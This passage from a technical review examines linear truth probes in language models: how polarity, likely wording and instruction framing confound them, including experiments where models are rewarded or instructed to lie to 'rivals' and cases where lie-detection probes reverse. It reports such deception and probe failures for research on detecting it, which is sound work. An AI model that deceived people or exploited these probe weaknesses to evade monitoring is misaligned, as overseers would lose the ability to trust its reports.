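The researchers used six topics, including cities, translations and chemical symbols, with equal numbers of statements from each. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, they fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. True and false statements separated well along t_G, whether affirmative or negated, while t_P classified the affirmative statements correctly and nearly all the negated ones incorrectly. They also applied principal component analysis to the average true and false hidden states of each dataset. The first two components explained more than 60% of the variance and roughly matched t_G and t_P, with cosine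 similarities of 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no third component of similar size.

t_A and t_N could describe the data equally well, but t_G and t_P also cover statements with no clear polarity. True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along t_G but not along t_P.

### Why the probe fails or reverses

Suppose a researcher fits a difference-of-means probe to affirmative statements only. Since p is always 1, the two directions cannot be told apart, and the probe learns their sum:

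w = t_G + t_P

After centring, a true negated statement has the hidden state t_G − t_P, plus whatever variation has nothing to do with truth. Its score is

w · (t_G − t_P) = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not the two directions are perpendicular. A false negated statement gets the same score with the opposite sign. On negated statements, the probe therefore works if t_G is longer, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and ranks false ones above true ones if t_P is longer. In the table below, t_G is (2, 0) and only the length of t_P changes.

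| t_P | Probe w | Score of a true affirmative statement | Score of a true negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 13 | −5 |

The score on affirmative statements is highest in the last row, where the probe gets negated statements backwards. A test of only affirmative statements would therefore rank the worst case highest.

For LDA, the probe is Σ⁻¹(t_G + t_P), and a true negated statement scores t_GᵀΣ⁻¹t_G − t_PᵀΣ⁻¹t_P. The rule is the same, except that a direction counts for more if other factors cause little variation in the hidden states along it.

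Vicidomini measured a reversal of this kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B. He wrote each fact as true and false statements, in both affirmative and negated form, and chose layer 14 using only the affirmative statements. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out affirmative facts but 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.95 on the negated facts. The cosine similarity between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If t_A and t_N are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, so the formula correctly predicts the reversal.

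### How the balance changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Layer | Share explained by t_P | Share explained by t_G | Predicted result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.38 | About 0.10 | Reversed |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 | Near chance |
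| 16 | Smaller than t_G's share | Larger than t_P's share | Better than chance |

The last column applies the formula above to a probe trained on affirmative statements. It assumes that t_G and t_P are roughly perpendicular, so each direction's share is roughly proportional to its squared length. At layer 7, t_P would then be about twice as long as t_G. This explains why city probes from layers 4 to 10 rank negated statements almost exactly backwards. City probes transfer well in the middle layers, where t_G is the longer direction.

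Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in deeper layers and aligned in still later ones. In the notation above, t_A · t_N goes from negative to zero to positive, so t_P is first longer than t_G, then equal in length, then shorter.

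Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. The two directions happen to be about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used. The early-layer probes capture the product τ·p, or whether the city and country match. Poulis and colleagues describe these probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading because polarity is the same in every statement the probes were trained on.

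### Training of Truth and Polarity Direction

Bürger and colleagues turned their account into a classifier called Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD). It uses equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements:

1. Fit t_G by least squares, as above.
2. Fit a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, using logistic regression with polarity as the label.
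3. Project each hidden state onto these two directions, which leaves two numbers per statement.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the two numbers, with truth as the label.

The direction in step 2 detects negation rather than truth, and it is different from t_P. TTPD needs it because affirmative and negated statements require slightly different cut-offs along t_G, and the second number lets the cut-off depend on polarity. In the first version of the paper, the researchers also multiplied the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens, because the projections shrink as statements get longer.

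TTPD leaves out the truth signal along t_P. Using it could improve accuracy, but the classifier would have to reverse the signal's sign for negated statements, so misjudging a statement's polarity would make the signal misleading.

In the final version of their paper, Bürger and colleagues report that TTPD was 94% accurate both on factual statements and on lies that models told in realistic scenarios. In the first version, ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data did about as well as TTPD on new topics, but worse on new types of statement and on lies. The balanced data therefore seem to matter more than the TTPD procedure for new topics.

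### Likely wording

A language model's training rewards it for predicting the next token, so its hidden states can be expected to contain information about how likely the text is. True statements are often likelier than false ones, and a probe could learn this difference instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it:

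| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Spanish-English translations | 0.95 |
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Translations, negated | −0.89 |

The correlation changes sign because "not" has little effect on which word the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. In these datasets, a direction for likely wording would therefore behave much like t_P, and a probe's success on negated statements is evidence that it relies on neither direction.

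For a more direct test, Marks and Tegmark built a control set called "likely", with 10,000 texts that make no factual claim to check. LLaMA-13B generated passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. A passage about sweaters ends with a likely token ("This study covers the latent demand outlook for"), and a programming question ends with an unlikely one ("I have installed python 3.7 together"). The researchers trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending and then applied the probes to true and false statements.

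Probes trained on text likelihood were accurate on some datasets, including the Spanish translations, where truth and probability are very strongly correlated. They did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Probes trained on truth labels for both affirmative and negated statements did not have this problem, so the hidden states must contain information about truth beyond how likely the text is. This comparison doesn't show that a particular truth probe ignores likelihood. Training only on affirmative city statements doesn't discourage a probe from using likelihood, because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.85 in that dataset.

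von Klinski and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B by making false answers likelier than true ones. Their prompts contain example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model expects the next answer to be wrong too. A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations still had an AUROC of 0.98. A version trained on the same statements inside a chat format reached 1.00. By contrast, two probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest scored only 0.40 and 0.59. Training on both polarities therefore seems to protect against likely wording even in prompts quite unlike the training data.

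### Why training on opposites helps

Marks and Tegmark explain why training a probe on two datasets together can help. If one feature correlates with truth in both datasets, and another correlates positively in one and negatively in the other, the second feature no longer predicts the label in the combined data, so the probe has to rely on the first. Adding negated statements stops both close association and likely wording from predicting the label.

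The proportion of negated statements matters. If a share q of the training statements are negated, the difference of means points along

t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P

With no negated statements this is t_G + t_P, and when half the statements are negated it is t_G alone. In Levinstein and Herrmann's test on scientific facts, q was about 0.03, which would leave 93% of t_P. The formula applies only loosely to their nonlinear probes, but it may explain why adding so few negated statements had so little effect. Given the variance shares from layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 37% of the training statements would have to be negated for the probe to rank negated statements better than chance.

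In the LLaMA-2 models, adding negated city statements to the training data raised average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because of better results on negated translations. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which are opposites without the word "not", also improved results on the other datasets, even though those have a very different structure. With both kinds of statement in the training data, the order of the numbers alone no longer predicts the label. However, difference of means performed poorly in the 70B model when trained on both affirmative and negated city statements, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

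Training a probe on statements paired with their negations is useful only with truth labels. Levinstein and Herrmann used such pairs with contrast-consistent search, the label-free method, and accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. This is enough for a low loss, which depends only on whether the outputs within each pair are confident and opposite. With truth labels, detecting "not" would not help the probe, because half of the negated statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann had standardised the affirmative and negated statements separately to hide the negation, but their probe was a small neural network, which can use differences that remain after the averages are equal.

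### Whether the general direction is a mixture

Training on opposites removes only the false signals whose opposites appear in the training data. Bürger and colleagues posted a summary of their paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and a commenter asked whether t_G might be a combination of narrower features, some of which could reverse on French text, for example.

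Suppose that t_G is the sum of a direction u that works in every language and a direction v that reverses in French. English training data cannot separate the two, just as affirmative data cannot separate t_G from t_P. By the earlier derivation, a true French statement would score |u|² − |v|², so the probe would fail in French if v were at least as long as u. Adding French statements to the training data would fix this, but the same problem could arise with any other feature that does not vary in the training data.

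The forum reply conceded that t_G could be such a combination, since nobody can test every change in the data. It pointed out that t_G was learned from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, yet still worked on new topics, new types of statement, other closing punctuation and lies told in role-play. These results make it less likely that t_G depends on a feature specific to any of those settings, but they provide little evidence about features that stayed the same throughout.

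After the researchers removed both t_G and t_P from the hidden states, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, which suggests that some features correlate with truth only within one topic. This is why the training data include equal numbers of statements from each topic.

Later work by von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, found a feature that reverses the ranking. When only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction, the probe that had scored 0.98 on the likelihood test fell to an AUROC of 0.07. The probe had been trained on both affirmative and negated statements, but on none in which a true answer broke an instruction.

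## Instructions, roles and expected answers as false signals of truth

"The city of Paris is in France" is true whether it follows an instruction to be honest, an instruction to lie, a request to play a character or a user's remark that Paris is in Spain. This context, or framing, can change a model's answer without changing the facts. When prompts contained a user's mistaken opinion, the models in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Framing also changes the hidden states, so a probe trained on truth labels may have learned features of the framing rather than truth.

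A probe trained to detect truth can instead detect the frame itself, such as an instruction to lie. It can also detect the prescribed answer, meaning the answer that the frame calls for. For the question "Is Paris in France?", the prescribed answer is yes if the prompt asks for honesty and no if it asks for a lie. In ordinary prompts the prescribed answer is always the true one, so data from these prompts cannot show whether a probe detects truth or the prescribed answer.

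### Crossing truth with the frame

Researchers can separate these signals the way they separated truth from polarity, by including every combination. Let τ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let f be 1 in the honest frame and −1 in the lying frame. If the model has to label each statement "True" or "False", the product τ·f gives the prescribed answer.

| Statement | Frame | τ | f | τ·f | Prescribed answer |
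|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | True |
| Paris is in Japan. | Honest | −1 | 1 | −1 | False |
| Paris is in France. | Lying | 1 | −1 | −1 | False |
| Paris is in Japan. | Lying | −1 | −1 | 1 | True |

The average hidden state of each group can then be written as

μ + τ·t_truth + f·t_frame + τ·f·t_answer

This is the decomposition used earlier for negation, except that the lying frame replaces "not" and the frame itself adds a term. A difference-of-means probe fitted only in the honest frame therefore learns t_truth + t_answer. If t_answer is longer than t_truth, the probe ranks false statements above true ones in the lying frame.

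The frame direction adds the same amount to every score within a frame, so it can change the AUROC only when the test data mix frames. If every true statement comes from an honest prompt and every false one from a lying prompt, a probe that detects only the frame has an AUROC of 1.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used this design to separate correctness from the model's own verdict on its answer. One model answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and, when asked whether this was correct, gave "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Lu compared wrong answers that the model endorsed with correct answers that it rejected. Ranking by correctness puts the rejected answers higher, while ranking by the model's verdict puts the endorsed ones higher. Lu fitted a difference-of-means probe to correctness labels on mathematics questions and tested it on questions about films, then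 did the reverse. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the probe ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher. Lu kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only confident verdicts, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use.

### How to identify what a probe detects

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Put the same true and false claims in both frames, and read the same token and layer in each.
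2. Fit a truth probe in one frame and test it in the other.
3. Fit another truth probe on both frames together, which is called mixed fitting.
4. Fit a probe that distinguishes the frames while the claims stay the same, and compare it with the truth probe.
5. Randomise which output symbol stands for which answer.
6. When comparing several prompts, score them all with one frozen probe as well as with a new probe for each.

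| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| A probe from the honest frame has an AUROC near 1 in the lying frame | It follows the content of the claim in both frames |
| It has an AUROC near 0 in the lying frame | It follows the prescribed answer or something that goes with it |
| It is near 0.5, but a probe fitted in the lying frame works | True and false claims still separate, but the first probe's direction misses the difference |
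| It is near 0.5, and a probe fitted in the lying frame fails too | No linear truth signal is detectable at that token and layer |
| The result changes when the output symbols change | The probe partly detects the symbol |
| Refitted probes disagree across prompts, but a frozen one is steady | The difference comes from the fitting, not from a lost signal |

An AUROC far below 0.5 is more informative than one of 0.5. Multiplying every score by −1 turns an AUROC of 0.05 into 0.95, so the hidden states must still separate true claims from false ones. Such a low result is therefore evidence that the model has not stopped representing the truth. Permanently reversing the scores would not fix the probe, because it would then fail on honest prompts. If the test set is small, an AUROC slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance.

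For the fourth step, researchers can use the method of Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They put the same factual statement after an honest and a deceptive system prompt (the opening instruction that sets a model's behaviour) and trained a logistic regression to tell which prompt preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe used only an incomplete claim, such as "The blue whale is the...". Across 2,000 such probes for Gemma-2-9B, the wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception in other data, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. A probe for the honest or deceptive frame is thus largely a probe for one way of phrasing it, so researchers should fit several probes with different phrasings.

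The angle between the frame and truth directions can be misleading. In the earlier worked example with a nuisance feature, the two coordinates of the hidden state lie along perpendicular directions but have a correlation of 0.71 within each class. Two perpendicular probes can therefore give similar scores. It is safer to also report how well each probe ranks examples by the other probe's labels.

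It also helps to calculate how often two labels agree before fitting anything. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on whether the prompt asked for a lie and hopes to detect lying. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive prompts, and only two possible answers, the labels agree at the rate

½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of false answers under that instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives this formula and applies it to several models. Llama-3.1-8B answered falsely 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time. Its labels were identical, and no analysis of those trials could show which one the probe had learned.

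### The ally and rival game

A game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this problem most thoroughly. The system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1. The table shows a trial where L stands for 0 and K for 1.

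| Label | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| The model's actual answer | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

On ally trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained on these trials are therefore the same probe, fitted to the same vectors and labels, with the same weights.

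The two labels are opposites on rival trials, so the probe's two AUROCs there add up to 1. Swapping the labels reverses which pairs are ranked correctly and leaves ties, which count as half, unchanged, so an AUROC of a becomes 1 − a. Suppose two rival trials with a secret bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.5, and two with a bit of 0 score 0.4 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs, 0.5 and 0.4, is in the right order for truth, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

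The researcher trained Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals by rewarding it for doing so. A truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1, while a false answer to a rival earned 1.5 and a truthful one lost 2. After each of three separate training runs, the model lied to rivals on every trial. The researcher applied logistic regression probes to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The table gives the probes' final-layer AUROC for the secret bit on rival trials, along with results for other models.

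| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
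| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The mixed-fit probe recovers the bit perfectly from the same hidden states, which rules out the reading of the 0.006 that training had taught Gemma to hide the truth. The cosine similarity between this probe's direction and the first one was positive (0.53 to 0.59) in four of the rewarded models, so its direction is not just the first one reversed.

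The last two models learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the bit, so their answers to rivals were false about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes did not reverse. Perfect aliasing therefore makes a reversal possible but does not guarantee one. A model whose answers to rivals don't depend on the bit can have a deception rate near 50%, so the paper recommends reporting the rate separately for each value of the bit.

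The results also depend on the layer probed. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly through layer 16, began to fail at around layer 24 and was almost fully reversed by layer 29 of 42. Mallen and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their models that answer wrongly for "Bob", where probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

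#### Limits of the game

The secret bit appears in the prompt, so the mixed-fit probe may just detect, from layer 4 onward, a copy of something the model has read. In a harder version, the model must infer the bit. In one prompt, for example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. The mixed-fit probe for an instructed Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But reward training never produced a model that reliably deceived rivals about an inferred bit, so the most striking result holds only for stated bits.

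Mixed fitting also used about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted probes. Without a comparison at equal size, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. But a shortage of data is unlikely to explain an AUROC near zero, because the ally-fitted probes were already perfect at earlier layers. The records also don't include the mixed-fit probes' AUROC on new ally trials, so the experiment has not established that one probe works for both roles.

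Mixed fitting requires prompts in which the model deceives and someone knows the truth. A developer who has never caught a model deceiving may have no such prompts.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model and compare the scores. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how this can create differences that do not appear when the same probe is used throughout. Llama-3.1-8B played a simpler version of the game, answering with the digit itself, under fifteen instructions about rivals. These ranged from considering whether revealing the value was wise to always lying and never revealing it.

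A probe fitted once, on ally trials under a reference instruction, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other fourteen instructions. When the researcher refitted the probe on ally trials for each instruction, its AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under the strongest instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the original probe 0.986. Both classified new ally trials perfectly, so testing them on ally trials could not have shown which one would fail on rival trials.

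The model's behaviour did not explain the spread in probe scores either. Under two of the instructions, the model gave false answers to rivals at nearly the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the probes refitted for those instructions scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A comparison across prompts needs both frozen and refitted probes. A frozen probe tests whether the same direction still predicts the label, while refitting tests whether any direction does. When the researcher applied mixed-fit probes from the stated-bit game to the inferred-bit game without refitting them, AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in a Gemma model where refitted probes reached 1.000.

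### Instructions to lie about facts

In the game, the "truth" is an arbitrary value in the prompt. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead used facts that models learn in training, including the city statements. Its prompts told the model to act as an honest assistant and assess a statement correctly, to act as a dishonest one and assess it incorrectly, or just to assess it. The table shows how often the answers matched the facts.

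| Model | Affirmative: neutral prompt | Affirmative: deceptive prompt | Negated: neutral prompt | Negated: deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 94% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% | 96% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 60% | 98% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% | 91% | 61% |

Long and colleagues say that all their models readily reverse their answers, but the table supports this only for some. Mistral-7B mostly ignored the instruction on affirmative statements. Labeling these trials by the instruction would therefore count many truthful answers as lies.

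Long and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, separately for each of three prompts. The label was the answer the prompt called for, so under the deceptive prompt a true statement was labelled "False". Probe accuracy was high under all three prompts and peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They conclude that the factual signal survives and that deception comes from a later change in which token the model selects.

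Their result supports the first half of this conclusion. Under the deceptive prompt, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the correct one, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other if its sign is reversed.

But separate probes for each prompt cannot show that one direction works across prompts. A single direction that predicted the prescribed answer under all three prompts would be t_answer, not a truth direction. Training a probe under the honest prompt and testing it under the deceptive one would distinguish the two, but the paper does not report this test.

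Long and colleagues also looked for where the deceptive instruction changes the hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the truthful and neutral prompts stayed similar, with cosine similarity above 0.95. A few features were active almost only under one instruction.

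These averages combine true and false statements. Averaging over balanced values of τ cancels t_truth and t_answer and leaves t_frame. The comparison therefore locates the effect of the instruction but can't show whether the truth direction flips.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B simple science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers. A probe fitted without any earlier conversation separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything with the opposite of the truth. The separation became much weaker, and it reversed after two example questions with opposite answers.

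They next tried mixed fitting with real facts, refitting the probe on questions from both settings. The new probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, a pre-written role-play had the model explain the spiritual power of chakras and eventually call itself a god. Non-factual answers to questions about the conversation's topic came to score higher than factual ones, though general science questions were roughly unaffected. Mixed fitting protected the probe against the frame in its training data but not against a different one. The reversal also appeared from about a third of the way through the model onward, so reading a middle layer, which worked in the ally and rival game, would not have prevented it.

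### The role-play stress test

Role-play adds a difficulty that opposite day lacks, because the character may have its own view of the facts. von Klinski and colleagues built a test from fifteen characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, an orthodox Party member from *1984* and a medieval physician. Each character had about 100 yes-no questions that it would answer incorrectly. Three models answered each question in one sentence, once in character and once as the default assistant. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the expected answer in both roles, which left 8,916 responses.

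In these data, a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the system prompt, because every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one follows a character description. The researchers therefore also placed both true and false answers after the same character description. After a flat-earther's prompt, for example, the answer might be that the Earth is a globe or that it is flat.

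They ran three further tests in which truth conflicted with another feature. One made false answers more likely, as described in the previous section. In another, the system prompt described a character with a private false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without asking the model to express it. In the third, the compliance test, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. For example, if the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

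The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for eight earlier probes, a chat version of one of them, and a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. The eight earlier probes differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Private belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
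| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Scenes where a character has a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
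| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe, with forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two columns show how much some probes relied on the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the same character description. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changed, as expected, because the prompt could not predict its training labels.

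Almost every earlier probe scored far below 0.5 on compliance. The exception scored 0.96 there but 0.00 on private belief, so it appears to be reversed rather than robust. By the reasoning above, the low scores mean that the probes detected a real difference between the answers that is tied more closely to following instructions than to truth. Most of the probes came from middle layers, so this failure is not limited to the final layers.

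The new probe is trained on a mix of data about cities, translations and chemical symbols. A third of the data are affirmative statements, a third are negated statements, and a third are yes-no questions with a system prompt that tells the model to give the factually wrong answer. Each question is followed by "yes" or "no" and labelled by whether that answer is factually correct. For these questions, the wrong answer follows the instruction, and the model also assigns it more than 99% of the probability.

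The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, since the training data were built to separate those features from truth. The role-play results are stronger evidence, because the training data included no characters. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for all three models on both versions of the role-play data, although it did worse on fictional characters than on the others.

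The three tests do not catch every false signal. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt. Some other feature must have caused this failure, possibly how well an answer fits the character's world. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found a direction for what people of a past era believed that was nearly perpendicular to its truth direction (covered in a later section).

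Probes may need separate training data for cases where the user states an opinion. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on four other kinds of truth did not transfer to lies told to agree with a user.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

The text around a statement can change the truth direction even when the model is only asked for an honest assessment. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained a probe for each version at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

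For simple city statements, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in many layers. Three other requests for an assessment gave directions close to the first question's, even though one asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and another implied a yes-or-no answer. Probes trained on plain statements also did worse when the question was present. The drop in performance was sharp at certain layers for single city facts and their negations, and large throughout for the counting tasks.

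But the question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, it raised the average AUROC of the one-step-sum probe on the three simplest city tasks from 0.96 to 1.00. The two-step-sum probe, which had transferred weakly without the question, reached 0.96. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor. The question also improved transfer in the two Gemma models, but mainly from counting tasks to simple facts.

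Poulis and colleagues checked several simpler explanations:

- **Punctuation.** The probe read a full stop in plain statements and a colon after "Answer". Replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the direction.
- **Extra words.** Starting with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." also moved the direction, but less, and transfer stayed about the same as for plain statements.
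- **The cue to answer.** With the question but without the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one for plain statements.

The better transfer at "Answer:" has another possible explanation. The model is about to give its verdict there, and all these prompts call for the true verdict. The transfer could therefore come from a direction for "yes, correct" versus "no" that all the tasks share once the model has to answer. Truth and the expected answer would then again be perfectly aliased. A particular output word is an unlikely cause, because probes for differently worded questions had similar directions, but the cause could still be an intention to affirm or deny.

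Asking the model to give the wrong verdict would distinguish between the two explanations. If the arithmetic probe still ranked true city statements above false ones, the question would have produced a more general truth direction. If it ranked the false ones higher, the question would only have made the model's upcoming answer easier to detect. Until someone runs this test, a probe trained with such a question is best used only on prompts that ask for an honest answer.

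## Removing a framing direction from the hidden states

If most true statements in the training data follow honest prompts and most false ones follow deceptive prompts, a truth probe partly learns to detect the prompt type. Researchers can correct this by rebalancing the data or by concept erasure, which edits the hidden states so that no linear classifier can predict the prompt type from them.

### A probe that learns the frame

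Suppose each hidden state has two numbers:

h = t·e₁ + 2f·e₂

Here t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, f is 1 in the honest frame and −1 in the deceptive frame, e₁ is (1, 0) and e₂ is (0, 1). The two frames are equally common, but 90% of the honest-frame statements and 10% of the deceptive-frame statements are true. Among true statements, f therefore averages 0.8, so their average hidden state is (1, 1.6). The average for false statements is (−1, −1.6), so the difference of means is (2, 3.2). Its cosine similarity with the truth axis e₁ is 2/√(2² + 3.2²) = 0.53.

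| Statement | Share of data | Score with w = (2, 3.2) | After subtracting the frame's average | After removing e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, true | 45% | 8.4 | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Honest, false | 5% | 4.4 | (−1.8, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Deceptive, true | 5% | −4.4 | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Deceptive, false | 45% | −8.4 | (−0.2, 0) | (−1, 0) |

With a cut-off at zero, the probe classifies every honest-frame statement as true and every deceptive-frame statement as false. Its accuracy is 90% on data like its training data, 50% if truth and frame are unrelated, and 10% if their correlation reverses.

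### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to give all four combinations of truth and frame equal weight. Researchers can discard surplus examples, or keep them all and average the truth difference over the two frames:

δ = ½[(μ_true,honest − μ_false,honest) + (μ_true,deceptive − μ_false,deceptive)]

Both differences in the example are (2, 0), so δ is (2, 0) and lies on the truth axis. Anything that a frame adds equally to true and false statements cancels in the subtraction, even if nobody has identified it. The hidden states are unchanged, so they lose no useful information.

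Balancing requires examples of every combination of truth value and framing. If no true statement follows a deceptive prompt, μ_true,deceptive is unknown and cannot be estimated by reweighting the other examples. If only a few do, their average will be unreliable.

### Subtracting each frame's average

Another option is to centre each frame separately by subtracting its average, as with mixed topics earlier. But if the frames contain different shares of true statements, their averages also contain some of the truth signal. In the example, the averages are (0.8, 2) and (−0.8, −2), and subtracting them gives the fourth column of the table.

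The difference of means now points along e₁, but its length has shrunk from 2 to 0.72. In general, the subtraction multiplies this length by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between truth and frame, here 0.8. Most true statements are now only 0.2 above the cut-off. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 along e₁, accuracy would be 62%, compared with 84% if the subtraction had removed only the frame.

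The frame is also still detectable among statements with the same truth value, since true statements are at 0.2 in the honest frame and at 1.8 in the deceptive one. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this kind of subtraction can make the targeted information easier to detect. They tried to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube from the vectors that image models compute from chest X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a small neural network detected the tube better after the subtraction, with AUROC rising by 0.07 to 0.14.

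The remedy is to subtract the midpoint between a frame's true and false averages, which is (0, 2) for the honest frame and (0, −2) for the deceptive one. This leaves exactly (t, 0). However, the method requires knowing which frame each new statement comes from, and a frame absent from the training data has no midpoint to subtract.

### Projecting out one direction

Projection uses the same edit for every hidden state, so it doesn't require the frame of a new statement:

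h′ = h − (h · u)u

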